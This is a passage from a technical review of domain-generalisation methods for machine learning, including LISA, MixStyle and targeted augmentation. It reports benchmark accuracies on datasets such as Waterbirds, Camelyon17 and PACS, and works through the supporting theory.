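The bird photographs come from Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto pictures of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land and 184 show landbirds on water. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Yao and colleagues reported. IRM is invariant risk minimisation. Upweighting gives small groups more influence in training, and Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the largest error.

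| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% |
| Plain mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 75.6% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% |
| Plain mixup with upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% |

LISA came close to the 75% ceiling on the digits, while plain mixup barely improved on ERM. But upweighting alone produced most of the gain on both datasets. All four groups also appear in the training data, so these experiments test a change in the proportions of known groups rather than a new domain.

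Five other datasets did use unseen domains. Camelyon17 is the tumour task from five hospitals described at the start. FMoW consists of satellite images, with models tested on later years and scored on the worst region. RxRx1 contains microscope images of treated cells from new experimental batches. Amazon contains reviews by new reviewers, and models are scored at the 10th percentile of reviewers. In MetaShift, models must tell cats from dogs in new surroundings and are scored on the worst group. The "Same label and domain" column shows a control that mixes only examples that share both.

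| Dataset | ERM | Plain mixup | Same label and domain | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 71.2% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| RxRx1 | 29.9% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 31.9% |
| Amazon | 53.8% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| MetaShift | 52.1% | 51.3% | 52.7% | 54.2% |

LISA had the best score on all five datasets, ahead of ERM and seven other methods, but four of its five gains over ERM were between about 1 and 3 points. The fifth, at Camelyon17's test hospital, was nearly 7 points, with a standard deviation of more than 6 points across ten training runs. At the dataset's other unseen hospital, which is used for validation, LISA scored 81.8%, compared with 84.9% for ERM.

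MetaShift lets researchers vary how far the test domain lies from the training data. The test pictures showed cats and dogs with shelves, while the training pictures showed dogs in settings increasingly unlike that, from cabinets and beds to beaches and surfboards. At the four distances, from nearest to farthest, LISA beat the best rival by 1.2, 0.8, 1.9 and 3.3 percentage points. (The larger figures in the paper, up to 9.6%, are relative gains.) LISA's lead was largest at the greatest distance, where every method did badly and LISA's accuracy was 37.5%, down from 81.3% at the smallest distance.

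### Measured invariance

To test whether the predictions had become invariant, Yao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the domain from the network's outputs. On the coloured digits, it was right 82.9% of the time under ERM, 92.3% under plain mixup and 58.4% under LISA. Random guessing between the two colours would give 50%. Plain mixup therefore made the colour easier to recover than ERM did. The differences were much smaller on Waterbirds, where the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.0% under ERM to 90.3% under LISA, and on Camelyon17, where it fell from 49.4% to 45.2%.

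This measure is flawed when domain and label are correlated, because an output that predicts the label also predicts the domain to some extent. In the Waterbirds training images, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. Someone could therefore guess the background with 95% accuracy from the output of a perfect bird classifier, even if the classifier ignored the background.

A better measure tests whether the distribution of outputs for each label stays the same across domains. The average divergence between domains, where zero means identical distributions, fell from 6.29 under ERM to 0.57 under LISA on the digits, from 1.89 to 0.13 on Waterbirds, and from 1.54 to 0.72 on Camelyon17. Plain mixup's divergence on Camelyon17 was almost as low, at 0.79, but its accuracy at the new hospital was 6 points below LISA's, so more invariant outputs evidently do not explain that difference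 in accuracy.

The hidden features changed less. Within each label, their divergence between domains fell by 75% on the digits, but by only 8% on Camelyon17 and 7% on MetaShift.

### When the domain labels did not help

On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, the best version of LISA ignored the domain labels and mixed any two examples of the same class. Yao and colleagues suggest that domain and label are only weakly related in these datasets. They measured the association, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.0004 for Camelyon17, 0.007 for RxRx1 and 0.11 for FMoW, compared with 0.60 for the coloured digits. In Camelyon17, the hospital a training patch comes from barely predicts whether it contains tumour. The theorem therefore cannot explain LISA's gain on Camelyon17, its largest on an unseen domain, because there was hardly any spurious correlation to remove.

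The gain could still come from invariance. Pairs chosen without regard to domain often combine images from different domains. With three training hospitals of equal size, two-thirds of random same-label pairs would come from different hospitals. On RxRx1, each of the 33 training batches holds one image per treatment, so nearly every pair of different images with the same label crosses batches. Training on blends of such pairs can make a network less sensitive to stain or lighting, even when neither predicts the label. The FMoW result is consistent with this, because mixing within a single domain gave no improvement over ERM there.

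The other possible cause is ordinary regularisation, which makes a network fit its training data less closely and so helps on any new images. On Camelyon17, mixing within one hospital scored 1.6 points lower than LISA, well within the variation between runs. On RxRx1, LISA gained 5.3 points over ERM on new images from the training batches but only 2.0 points on new batches. A method that mainly removed batch effects should have gained more on the new batches. For these two datasets, regularisation is the better-supported explanation.

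### Rebalancing without mixing

Choosing pairs also changes how often each kind of example appears in training. As with the stained patches, LISA's same-label pairs of coloured digits remove the correlation even without averaging. Yao and colleagues also drew a separate batch from each group in datasets of this kind, which gives small groups more weight from the start.

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, tested this explanation with a control that the earlier work lacked. They selected pairs by LISA's rules and several others, but put the two examples into the batch separately instead of blending them. The results on five datasets varied:

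- On Waterbirds, the best form of selective mixing did no better than sampling all four groups equally often. Rebalancing explained the whole gain.
- On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the best selection rule worked better without mixing.
- On hospital readmissions and on the subject categories of scientific papers, rebalancing and ordinary mixup each contributed, and their effects roughly added up.
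- On Yearbook, a set of school portraits from different decades, mixing within a class gave a real benefit that rebalancing could not explain. Combining it with equal sampling of the classes gave the best result of all.

Rebalancing helps when the test data are more balanced than the training data. In the readmission records, the larger class made up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data, so sampling both classes equally shifted the training balance in the same direction as the test data. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods of Yearbook, making the test data less balanced than the training data, the methods that had helped made performance worse. A developer who has no data from the new domain cannot know whether it will be more or less balanced than the training data.

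In more recent work on text, rebalancing the training data to remove the association between a text's source and its label was also a strong baseline. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 methods, including mixup and LISA, on data where this association changes after training. In one example, a clinic first supplies notes selected for mentions of drug abuse and later supplies ordinary notes.

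### Successors and later tests

LISA protects against a change in how common each group is, assuming each group keeps its appearance. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, broke that assumption by changing the minority group between training and testing. On the coloured digits, they rotated the minority group's test images by 90 degrees. LISA's worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% on the original test to 42.9%, while Group DRO's fell from 73.1% to 65.9%. LISA's result varied by 10 points between runs, but the gap between the two methods was more than twice that. On Waterbirds, the minority group was waterfowl over land in training and seabirds over land in testing, and LISA scored 79.1% to Group DRO's 91.7%. On photographs of faces, where the minority group wore glasses only in the test, the two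 methods were nearly equal at about 60%.

LISA also needs someone to label the relevant domains when the spurious correlation is strong. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a related limit on Group DRO. For any division of the data into groups, there is at least one group whose omission means that either ERM is among Group DRO's solutions or some solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. They argue that the same concern applies to other methods that require the groups in advance.

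Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) choose pairs without group labels in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a small auxiliary network, which tends to rely on the easy spurious features. The method treats the examples this network misclassifies as minority examples and the rest as majority examples. The main network then blends the features of each majority example with those of a random minority example of the same class. The minority example's weight in the blend is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. Minority examples are left unmixed.

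This weakens a spurious feature without fully balancing it. In the coloured digits, if the method identified the minority colour perfectly and the features recorded redness directly, average redness would be 0.6 for high digits and 0.4 for low ones, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 before. Larger minority shares and blending across classes both reduced accuracy in tests on language tasks.

Korakakis and colleagues also ran LISA and plain mixup, which provides a later check on the 2022 results. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using cases where the words the two sentences share are misleading.

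| Test | ERM | Plain mixup | LISA | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 62.4% | 69.3% | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| CivilComments, minority accuracy | 63.5% | 66.9% | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Amazon, 10th percentile of reviewers | 53.8% | 52.4% | 53.9% | 55.2% |

LISA again clearly beat ERM on CivilComments, where the groups are known. On Amazon, the only test in the table with unseen domains, its lead over ERM was 0.1 points, down from 0.9 in 2022. On GLUE-X, a collection of language tasks tested on text from new sources, plain mixup scored 69.4%, ERM 69.3% and InterpoLL 72.4%. LISA could not be used on GLUE-X because the training data had no group labels.

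## Mixing the style of images

LISA and its successors change which examples get blended, but each blend still contains the content of both examples. Style mixing blends only appearance. For example, a photograph of a dog takes on some of the colour and contrast of a cartoon, but the dog keeps its outline and the label stays "dog".

Mixing styles to generalise to a new domain requires two assumptions about an image's content $c$ (what it shows) and style $s$ (how it looks). The first is that the label depends only on the content, so that $P(Y\mid c,s)=P(Y\mid c)$. The second is that the new domain differs from the training domains only in its distribution of styles. Tissue patches probably come close to meeting both, since hospitals seem to differ mainly in staining. Classifying photographs as day or night breaks the first assumption, because darkening a noon photograph enough should change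 its label.

### Why channel statistics carry appearance

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a horizontal edge or a patch of red, occurs at each position. The channel's mean measures how much of the pattern the image contains, and its standard deviation measures how much the pattern's strength varies across positions. Rearranging the values within a channel would change neither number, so these style statistics carry little information about shape.

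Style transfer repaints one picture in the manner of another. One technique, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), does this by replacing the first picture's channel statistics with those of the second. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) plotted these statistics from an early layer of a network trained on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The four kinds of image formed clearly separate clusters.

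Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020), in *Permuted AdaIN*, swapped the channel statistics of two images inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The output had the colours and overall look of the second image but the fine detail of the first. An older style-transfer method changed the detail as well, giving a cat the texture of elephant skin. Channel statistics therefore capture mainly brightness, contrast, lighting and colour, which is less than "style" usually means. A network can still use them to predict labels, and Nuriel and colleagues mention an early face-recognition system that relied on average brightness.

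### MixStyle step by step

Zhou and colleagues' method, MixStyle, alters the feature map $x$ of each image inside the network during training:

1. Pair $x$ with the feature map $\tilde{x}$ of another image in the batch, from a different domain if domain labels are available.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every channel in both maps.
3. Normalise each channel of $x$ by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
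4. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$, average the two images' statistics with it, and rescale the normalised map to the result.

$$\text{MixStyle}(x)=\sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu_{\text{mix}},$$

$$\mu_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(\tilde{x}),\qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(\tilde{x}).$$

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the partner's has mean 6 and standard deviation 3, and $\lambda=0.75$. The mixed mean is $0.75\times2+0.25\times6=3$, and the mixed standard deviation is $0.75\times1+0.25\times3=1.5$. An activation of 3, which is one standard deviation above the original mean, becomes $3+1.5=4.5$, which is one standard deviation above the mixed mean. Every position stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean, so the spatial pattern survives. The partner contributes only its mean and standard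 deviation for each channel.

The image keeps its label, and the training loss stays the same. Zhou and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from $\text{Beta}(0.1,0.1)$, so most feature maps either keep nearly all of their own style or take on nearly all of their partner's. They apply MixStyle in a random half of the training steps and turn it off at test time. Training the network to give the same content the same label in several styles pushes its prediction for each image to stay constant when the style changes.

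Applying MixStyle to the noon and midnight photographs from earlier would produce something like a dimmer noon street, without the translucent car. It would not produce dusk, because a weighted average cannot be redder than both photographs.

### What the gain depends on

Zhou and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on three of the four PACS domains and tested it on the fourth, using each domain in turn as the test domain.

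| Training | Average accuracy on the unseen domain |
|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5% |
| Mixup | 78.5% |
| MixStyle, partner from the same domain | 80.4% |
| MixStyle, random partner | 82.8% |
| MixStyle, partner from a different domain | 83.7% |
| Random partner, statistics replaced instead of mixed | 82.1% |

Most of the improvement was on paintings (77.0% to 84.1%) and sketches (69.2% to 75.9%), while accuracy on photographs stayed at about 96%. Interpolation itself contributed little, and most of the benefit came from separating an image's style from its content. Replacing an image's statistics outright gave 2.6 of the 3.3 points gained with random partners, and the remaining difference is within the variation between runs.

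Where the mixing was applied in the network mattered far more. ResNet-18 has four blocks of layers. Mixing after the first block gave 80.1% accuracy, mixing after each of the first two gave 81.6%, and mixing after each of the first three gave 82.8%. Adding the fourth reduced accuracy to 75.6%, below ERM. After the last block, the network averages each channel over all positions and passes only those means to the classifier. These means encode the class, so mixing them changes the content while the label stays the same. The assumption that statistics carry only style therefore fails after the last block, even on a dataset where the method works.

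The same happened in matching photographs of a person taken by different cameras. Mixing after the first two blocks raised the average precision on an unseen set of cameras from 19.3% to 23.8%, but mixing after all four reduced it to 10.2%. MixStyle also improved a game-playing policy on unseen levels. *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), a longer version of the work, extends the method to unlabelled images by first guessing their labels.

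### Swapping or sampling the statistics

Permuted AdaIN, or pAdaIN, gives an image all of its partner's statistics. It can act at every convolutional layer, with a probability of 1% at each. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 77.1% to 77.7%. To test whether the swaps destroyed information about texture, Nuriel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise textures from the network's features. The classifier was most accurate at the 1% setting, which was also best for recognising objects. By contrast, a network trained partly on fully stylised images recognised textures slightly less well than an ordinary one (88.7% compared with 89.2%).

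Two photographs show how relying less on overall appearance can help or hurt a network. The pAdaIN network recognised a shark lying on land, which the ordinary network called a pillow. But it labelled an ostrich behind a chain-link fence as a fence, which counted as an error.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that a partner fixes both the direction and the maximum size of the change. Their method, DSU, draws new statistics at random around the image's own:

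$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\mu(x)+\epsilon_\mu\Sigma_\mu,\qquad \sigma_{\text{new}}=\sigma(x)+\epsilon_\sigma\Sigma_\sigma.$$

Here $\epsilon_\mu$ and $\epsilon_\sigma$ are standard normal random numbers, and $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\sigma$ measure how much the means and standard deviations vary across the batch. If the batch contained only the two images in the worked example, $\Sigma_\mu$ would be 2. Then $\epsilon_\mu=-1$ would move the first image's mean from 2 to 0, whereas MixStyle can only produce means between 2 and 6.

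Li and colleagues compared the three methods on PACS and on a segmentation task, in which a model trained on computer-game scenes assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel in images of real streets. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, as a percentage of the area they cover together. The table gives the average over classes.

| Method | New statistics | PACS accuracy | Segmentation score on real streets |
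|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 79.0% | 37.0 |
| pAdaIN | The partner's | 82.5% | 38.3 |
| MixStyle | Between the image's own and the partner's | 82.8% | 40.3 |
| DSU | Drawn around the image's own | 84.1% | 43.1 |

DSU did best on both, which suggests that going beyond the training styles helps more than interpolating between them. The styles it samples still depend on the variation in the training batch, so they stay close to the training styles when all the training images come from one domain and look alike.

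### Mixing more than the mean and standard deviation

Rescaling a channel leaves the shape of its distribution unchanged, so a lopsided distribution stays lopsided. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, point out that real feature distributions are much more complicated than the Gaussian, which the mean and standard deviation describe completely. Their method, EFDMix, sorts the activations of both images and averages them rank by rank. In the notation of *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023),

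$$\text{EFDMix}(x)_{\tau_i}=\lambda\,x_{\tau_i}+(1-\lambda)\,y_{\kappa_i},$$

where $\tau_i$ and $\kappa_i$ are the positions of the $i$-th smallest values in the image $x$ and its partner $y$. If the sorted activations are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 4, 5, 6, 7, then $\lambda=0.5$ gives 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 8.5, each placed where the image's own value stood.

An intermediate option adds just one or two further statistics. Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, use skewness $\gamma$, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are. Their first variant mixes the two images' skewness with the same $\lambda$ and adds a cubic term:

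$$\text{MixStyle}(x)+\beta\,\gamma_{\text{mix}}\,\hat{x}^3\,\sigma_{\text{mix}},\qquad \hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)},\quad \beta=0.3.$$

In the worked example, a mixed skewness of 0.5 would add 0.225 to the activation one standard deviation above the mean, but about 6.1 to an activation three standard deviations above it. The second variant adds a similar fourth-power term for kurtosis.

Batool and colleagues trained a network on brain scans of 4,647 people to distinguish between normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease, then tested it on three other cohorts. The scores below range from 0 to 1, account for both missed cases and false alarms, and weight each diagnosis equally.

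| Test cohort | Baseline | MixStyle | Skewness added | Skewness and kurtosis added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.508 |
| AIBL | 0.575 | 0.538 | 0.629 | 0.560 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.534 | 0.518 | 0.540 | 0.538 |

Plain MixStyle performed below the baseline on all three cohorts. In a larger comparison over ten runs, the skewness variant beat the baseline by 0.027, 0.052 and 0.034, and the first two gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These gains may not be due to skewness alone, because the variant altered features 90% of the time and tended to mix them more evenly, while plain MixStyle altered them 50% of the time and used the usual $\alpha=0.1$. Matching the whole distribution scored 0.447 on ADNI, well below the baseline, and slightly above the baseline on the other two cohorts. Matching more of the distribution therefore does not reliably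 help, perhaps because some of it reflects the disease.

### Statistics for each label

All these methods give an image one style, which suits a photograph of a single object better than an aerial view of a harbour. In *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Almouradi and Aptoula (2026) describe how mixing the style of such an image can give ships the dark, even look of open water. Their method estimates where each label occurs, computes separate statistics for each region, and mixes statistics only between regions with the same label, using a separate $\lambda$ for each label.

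They tested this on three collections of aerial images with six shared labels, training on two collections and testing on the third. Mean average precision was 66.5% under ERM, 69.5% under MixStyle and 71.5% under the best label-by-label variant. This metric measures how well a model ranks images that contain a label above those that do not. For ships in one test collection, which illustrate the problem of contamination, MixStyle reduced average precision from 32.4% to 27.4%, while mixing label by label raised it to 43.4%.

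### Mixing Fourier amplitudes

Appearance can also be separated from content before an image enters the network. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, reconstructed images from each part alone. Images rebuilt from phase kept the visible structure of objects, while those rebuilt from amplitude kept mainly low-level statistics. Their augmentation therefore averages the amplitudes of two images and keeps the phase of the first:

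$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\mathcal{A}(x)+\lambda\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x}),\qquad x_{\text{mix}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{A}_{\text{mix}}\,e^{i\Phi(x)}\big).$$

A further loss directly encourages invariant predictions for each image by penalising differences between the predictions for its original and altered versions. The separation of style from content is imperfect because regular textures also depend on amplitude. For example, stripes at a fixed spacing produce a strong amplitude at one frequency, which averaging can weaken.

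### Splitting features by class and domain

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, do not assume in advance which numbers carry style. Their method, XDomainMix, trains a second classifier to recognise the domain from the encoder's features. It then scores every feature $z_k$ for its relevance to the class and to the domain:

$$\text{class score}=z_k\frac{\partial v_c}{\partial z_k},\qquad \text{domain score}=z_k\frac{\partial v_d}{\partial z_k}.$$

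Here $v_c$ and $v_d$ are the outputs for the correct class and the correct domain. The half of the features with the highest class scores count as class-specific. The share that counts as domain-specific grows from 10% to 50% in repeated cycles during training. The method then treats the features as follows:

- It averages features specific to both class and domain with those of an image of the same class from another domain.
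- It averages features specific only to the domain with those of an image of a different class from another domain.
- It leaves all other features unchanged.

The image keeps its label. With a probability of 20%, the method discards the features specific to both class and domain, so the network must classify the image without them.

The table compares accuracy on unseen domains. TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals taken at four locations, and DomainNet contains pictures in six visual styles. As before, FMoW results are for the worst region.

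| Dataset | ERM | MixStyle | LISA | XDomainMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 62.6% | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 32.9% | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 85.2% | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 44.0% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| DomainNet | 43.8% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |

MixStyle scored below ERM on four of the five datasets. These tests used larger networks than the original tests, and its advantage on PACS disappeared. Its low score on Camelyon17 is surprising because the shift is mainly in staining, although both that score and ERM's varied by more than 6 points between runs. XDomainMix had the highest average on every dataset, but beat ERM by only 0.2 points on DomainNet. On FMoW, mixing both groups of features without discarding any scored 31.9%, slightly below ERM. Adding the discarding step raised this to 35.9%, so mixing alone did not produce the gain.

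Liu and colleagues measured invariance in two ways, both on the training domains. The first compares features given the label. For each class, it sums the squared differences between the domains' feature covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. The second is the variance of the average loss across domains. Equal average losses do not guarantee any of the three kinds of invariance defined earlier, since a model can make different mistakes in two domains with the same average loss.

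Compared with ERM, XDomainMix reduced the covariance measure from 0.69 to 0.02 on PACS and from 3.60 to 0.11 on DomainNet. It also reduced the variance of the loss by about 79% on PACS and 9% on DomainNet. However, the covariance measure depends on the scale of the features. Halving every feature and doubling the classifier's weights would reduce the measure 16-fold without changing any predictions. The measure also predicts accuracy poorly. LISA scored 0.04 on PACS, far more invariant than ERM by this measure, but was 2.4 points less accurate than ERM on the unseen domains.

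### Restyling images before training

The methods above alter features or spectra during training. A developer can instead restyle the training images in advance. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) used AdaIN to give each scene from the game Grand Theft Auto V the style of a painting. They trained segmentation networks on the restyled images and tested them on three datasets of real streets.

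The experiments varied one design choice at a time. Increasing the number of paintings from 15 to 10,000 helped more than making several versions of each scene with the same 15. With 10,000 paintings, the complexity of their textures made almost no difference, as simple, medium and complex ones scored 32.1, 32.2 and 32.2. Paintings also worked better as a source of styles than photographs from the test datasets, so variety mattered more than resemblance to the new domain.

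The next table adds further steps to the large set of paintings. Scores are averages over the three test datasets for ResNet-18.

| Training images | Segmentation score |
|---|---|
| Original scenes only | 23.1 |
| Scenes restyled with 10,000 paintings | 32.5 |
| The same, with 20% original scenes | 33.0 |
| The same, with several styles per scene but no originals | 32.9 |
| Both additions | 33.8 |
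| Both additions and random colour distortion | 34.4 |

Restyling provided most of the gain, and the additions together contributed about 2 points. The method widens the training data more than it interpolates, because each scene takes the style of one painting, and combining restyled with original scenes only mixes two distributions. Simpler changes also achieve much of the effect. In a test with a different segmentation network, random changes of brightness, contrast and colour alone raised the score from 31.5 to 37.9, and the full method reached 40.7.

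### Generating new domains

Image generators can create whole domains. Zhou and colleagues describe two early examples, DLOW and L2A-OT. DLOW, which was designed for domain adaptation, learns to translate images from one domain to another and has a setting for how far to translate them, so it can create intermediate domains. L2A-OT trains a generator to make images as different as possible from the training domains, as measured by optimal transport, so it creates domains away from the training domains rather than between them. On PACS, L2A-OT scored 82.8%, the same as MixStyle with random partners, but needed much more memory and training time.

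More recent generators can do better. In Eisenhardt and colleagues' comparison on real streets, DIDEX, which generates new domains with a diffusion model, scored 47.5 with a ResNet-101 network, compared with 41.4 for their own method. DIDEX also changes the training procedure, so the images may not explain the whole difference. *SIDA* (2025) combines generation with style mixing when the developer can name the new domain, such as snow. It blends the style statistics of generated images from that domain with those from an auxiliary domain, then applies different styles to different patches of a training image.

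Generators can also change an image's content by mistake, which leaves it with the wrong label. In *FSDR*, Huang, Guan and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier generators for altering the structure of scenes, and they randomise frequency components instead. Object detection is especially sensitive to such errors because a detector must learn where an object is as well as what it is. In their review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) describe a method that mixes amplitudes but keeps the phase, so that the boxes marking the objects stay correct.

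### Textures, shapes and viewpoints

Restyling does the most harm when texture defines the class. Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that restyling can make such classes indistinguishable and degrade small objects. With their full method and a ResNet-50 network, the score for roads rose from 44.6 to 80.2, while the score for trains, a rare class, fell from 3.5 to 2.8.

Mixing styles also assumes that domains differ only in style, which is false when shape, scale or viewpoint changes. In Almouradi and Aptoula's three aerial collections, a pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground in the first, about 30 centimetres in the second and up to 8 metres in the third. A car 4.5 metres long spans 90 pixels in the first and 15 in the second, and no change to channel statistics can turn one into the other. Their best method scored 71.5%, but networks trained on the test collection itself averaged 95.4%. They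 attribute the gap partly to differences in scale, sensors and which labels occur together.

A simulator can vary viewing angle and distance directly by redrawing the vehicle. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that adding simulated military vehicles to a small set of real images improved detection, and that more variation in the simulation improved it further. Several studies they review found variation more useful than realism. But they conclude that broader training data cannot guarantee coverage of the conditions a detector will encounter.

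Adding even a few real images to synthetic training data often improves results greatly. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that real images may correct shortcuts based on artefacts of the simulation. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers. Style mixing works in the early layers, and in the PACS experiments it did damage in the last ones, so it may be unable to correct much of that difference.

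## Removing only the variation that misleads

Style mixing trains a network to ignore visual differences between domains, but some of those differences are useful. A camera trap, a fixed camera that photographs passing wildlife, takes every picture against nearly the same background. Classifiers learn these backgrounds and then do badly at new sites. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), on British camera traps, describes this problem as persistent. But the background also shows the habitat, which helps to identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. If the camera is in a Guatemalan forest rather than a Kenyan savanna, for example, the animal is not a wild elephant.

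Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, object to full invariance because a model that ignores everything that varies between cameras also ignores habitat. Species frequencies also differ between cameras, and when they do, forcing the features to match lowers accuracy. They propose randomising only the misleading details, such as the position of the trees, and leaving the habitat unchanged.

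### Four kinds of feature and three kinds of augmentation

Gao and colleagues sort features by whether they vary between domains and whether they predict the label across all possible domains. In the wildlife task, the four kinds are:

| | Predicts the label | Does not predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution in every domain | The animal | The direction it faces |
| Distribution varies by domain | The habitat | The number of trees |

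The number of trees can still predict the species within a small set of training cameras, by coincidence.

Each kind of augmentation replaces different features with random ones:

| Augmentation | Animal | Direction it faces | Habitat | Number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Kept | Random | Kept | Kept |
| Domain-invariant | Kept | Kept | Random | Random |
| Targeted | Kept | Kept | Kept | Random |

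Flipping a photograph left to right is a generic augmentation. Pasting the animal onto a background from any camera is close to domain-invariant. The targeted version uses only backgrounds from cameras that have recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat.

For the tumour patches from the five hospitals, the targeted augmentation converts each pixel's colour into amounts of dye, changes those amounts slightly at random, and converts them back to a colour. This varies the stain but preserves the shapes of the cells. Those shapes also vary by hospital, because nearly half the patients at one training hospital had later-stage cancer, while most at the other two had earlier-stage cancer.

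The third task is to recognise 31 bird species from sound recordings. The augmentation pastes a call onto another recording from the same region and varies the settings of the simulated microphone. It keeps regional sounds, such as the insects of the Amazon Basin, because they help identify the species.

### Why more examples from the same domains do not help

Gao and colleagues analyse a linear model in which each domain $d$ has useful attributes $\mu_{\text{robust}}^{(d)}$ and spurious attributes $\mu_{\text{spu}}^{(d)}$. All of them vary independently between domains with variance $\tau^2$. Within a domain, the observed features scatter around these attributes with variance $\sigma^2$. The label depends on the useful attributes, with weights $\beta_{\text{robust}}$, and on the features $o$ of the object itself, with weights $w$:

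$$y=\beta_{\text{robust}}^\top\mu_{\text{robust}}^{(d)}+w^\top o+\text{noise}.$$

Suppose there is one habitat attribute, with a true weight of 1, and one tree attribute, with a true weight of 0. Both attributes are 1 at camera A and −1 at camera B, so the average labels are also 1 and −1. Any two weights that sum to 1 reproduce these averages. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, least squares without an intercept gives each attribute a weight of 0.48. At a new camera with habitat 1 and trees −1, the model predicts 0, but the right answer is 1.

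A million more photographs from A and B would not change the weights, because they would only make the estimates of the same two averages more precise. Adding a camera with habitat 1 and trees −1 to the training set changes the weights to 0.90 for habitat and 0.03 for trees. In general, $D$ training domains supply at most $D$ independent combinations of attributes. If the attributes have more than $D$ dimensions in total, the data cannot fully separate the useful ones from the spurious ones, however many examples each domain has.

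The theorems concern excess error, which is the expected squared error on new domains beyond that of the best linear predictor. They assume unlimited examples from each training domain. Let $p_{\text{robust}}$ be the number of useful dimensions, $p_{\text{dom}}$ the number of useful and spurious dimensions together, $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$ the variance ratio, and

$$C=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

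The last column of the table is calculated assuming $\gamma^2=10$, $\tau^2=\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2=1$, 5 useful dimensions, 500 spurious ones and 200 training domains.

| Augmentation | Excess error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic, when $D<p_{\text{dom}}$ | At least $C\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$ | At least 0.55 |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly $C$ | 0.91 |
| Targeted | At most $C\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$ | At most 0.05 |

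The bound for targeted augmentation requires $\gamma^2>1$ and holds for any $r$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies

$$D>\frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{(1-r)^2}.$$

In the example, $C=10/11\approx0.909$. Without augmentation, the excess is at least $0.909\times(1-200/505)\approx0.549$. With targeted augmentation, $r=0.23$ requires at least 196 domains, so 200 are enough. The bound is then $0.909\times(0.005+0.0533)\approx0.053$.

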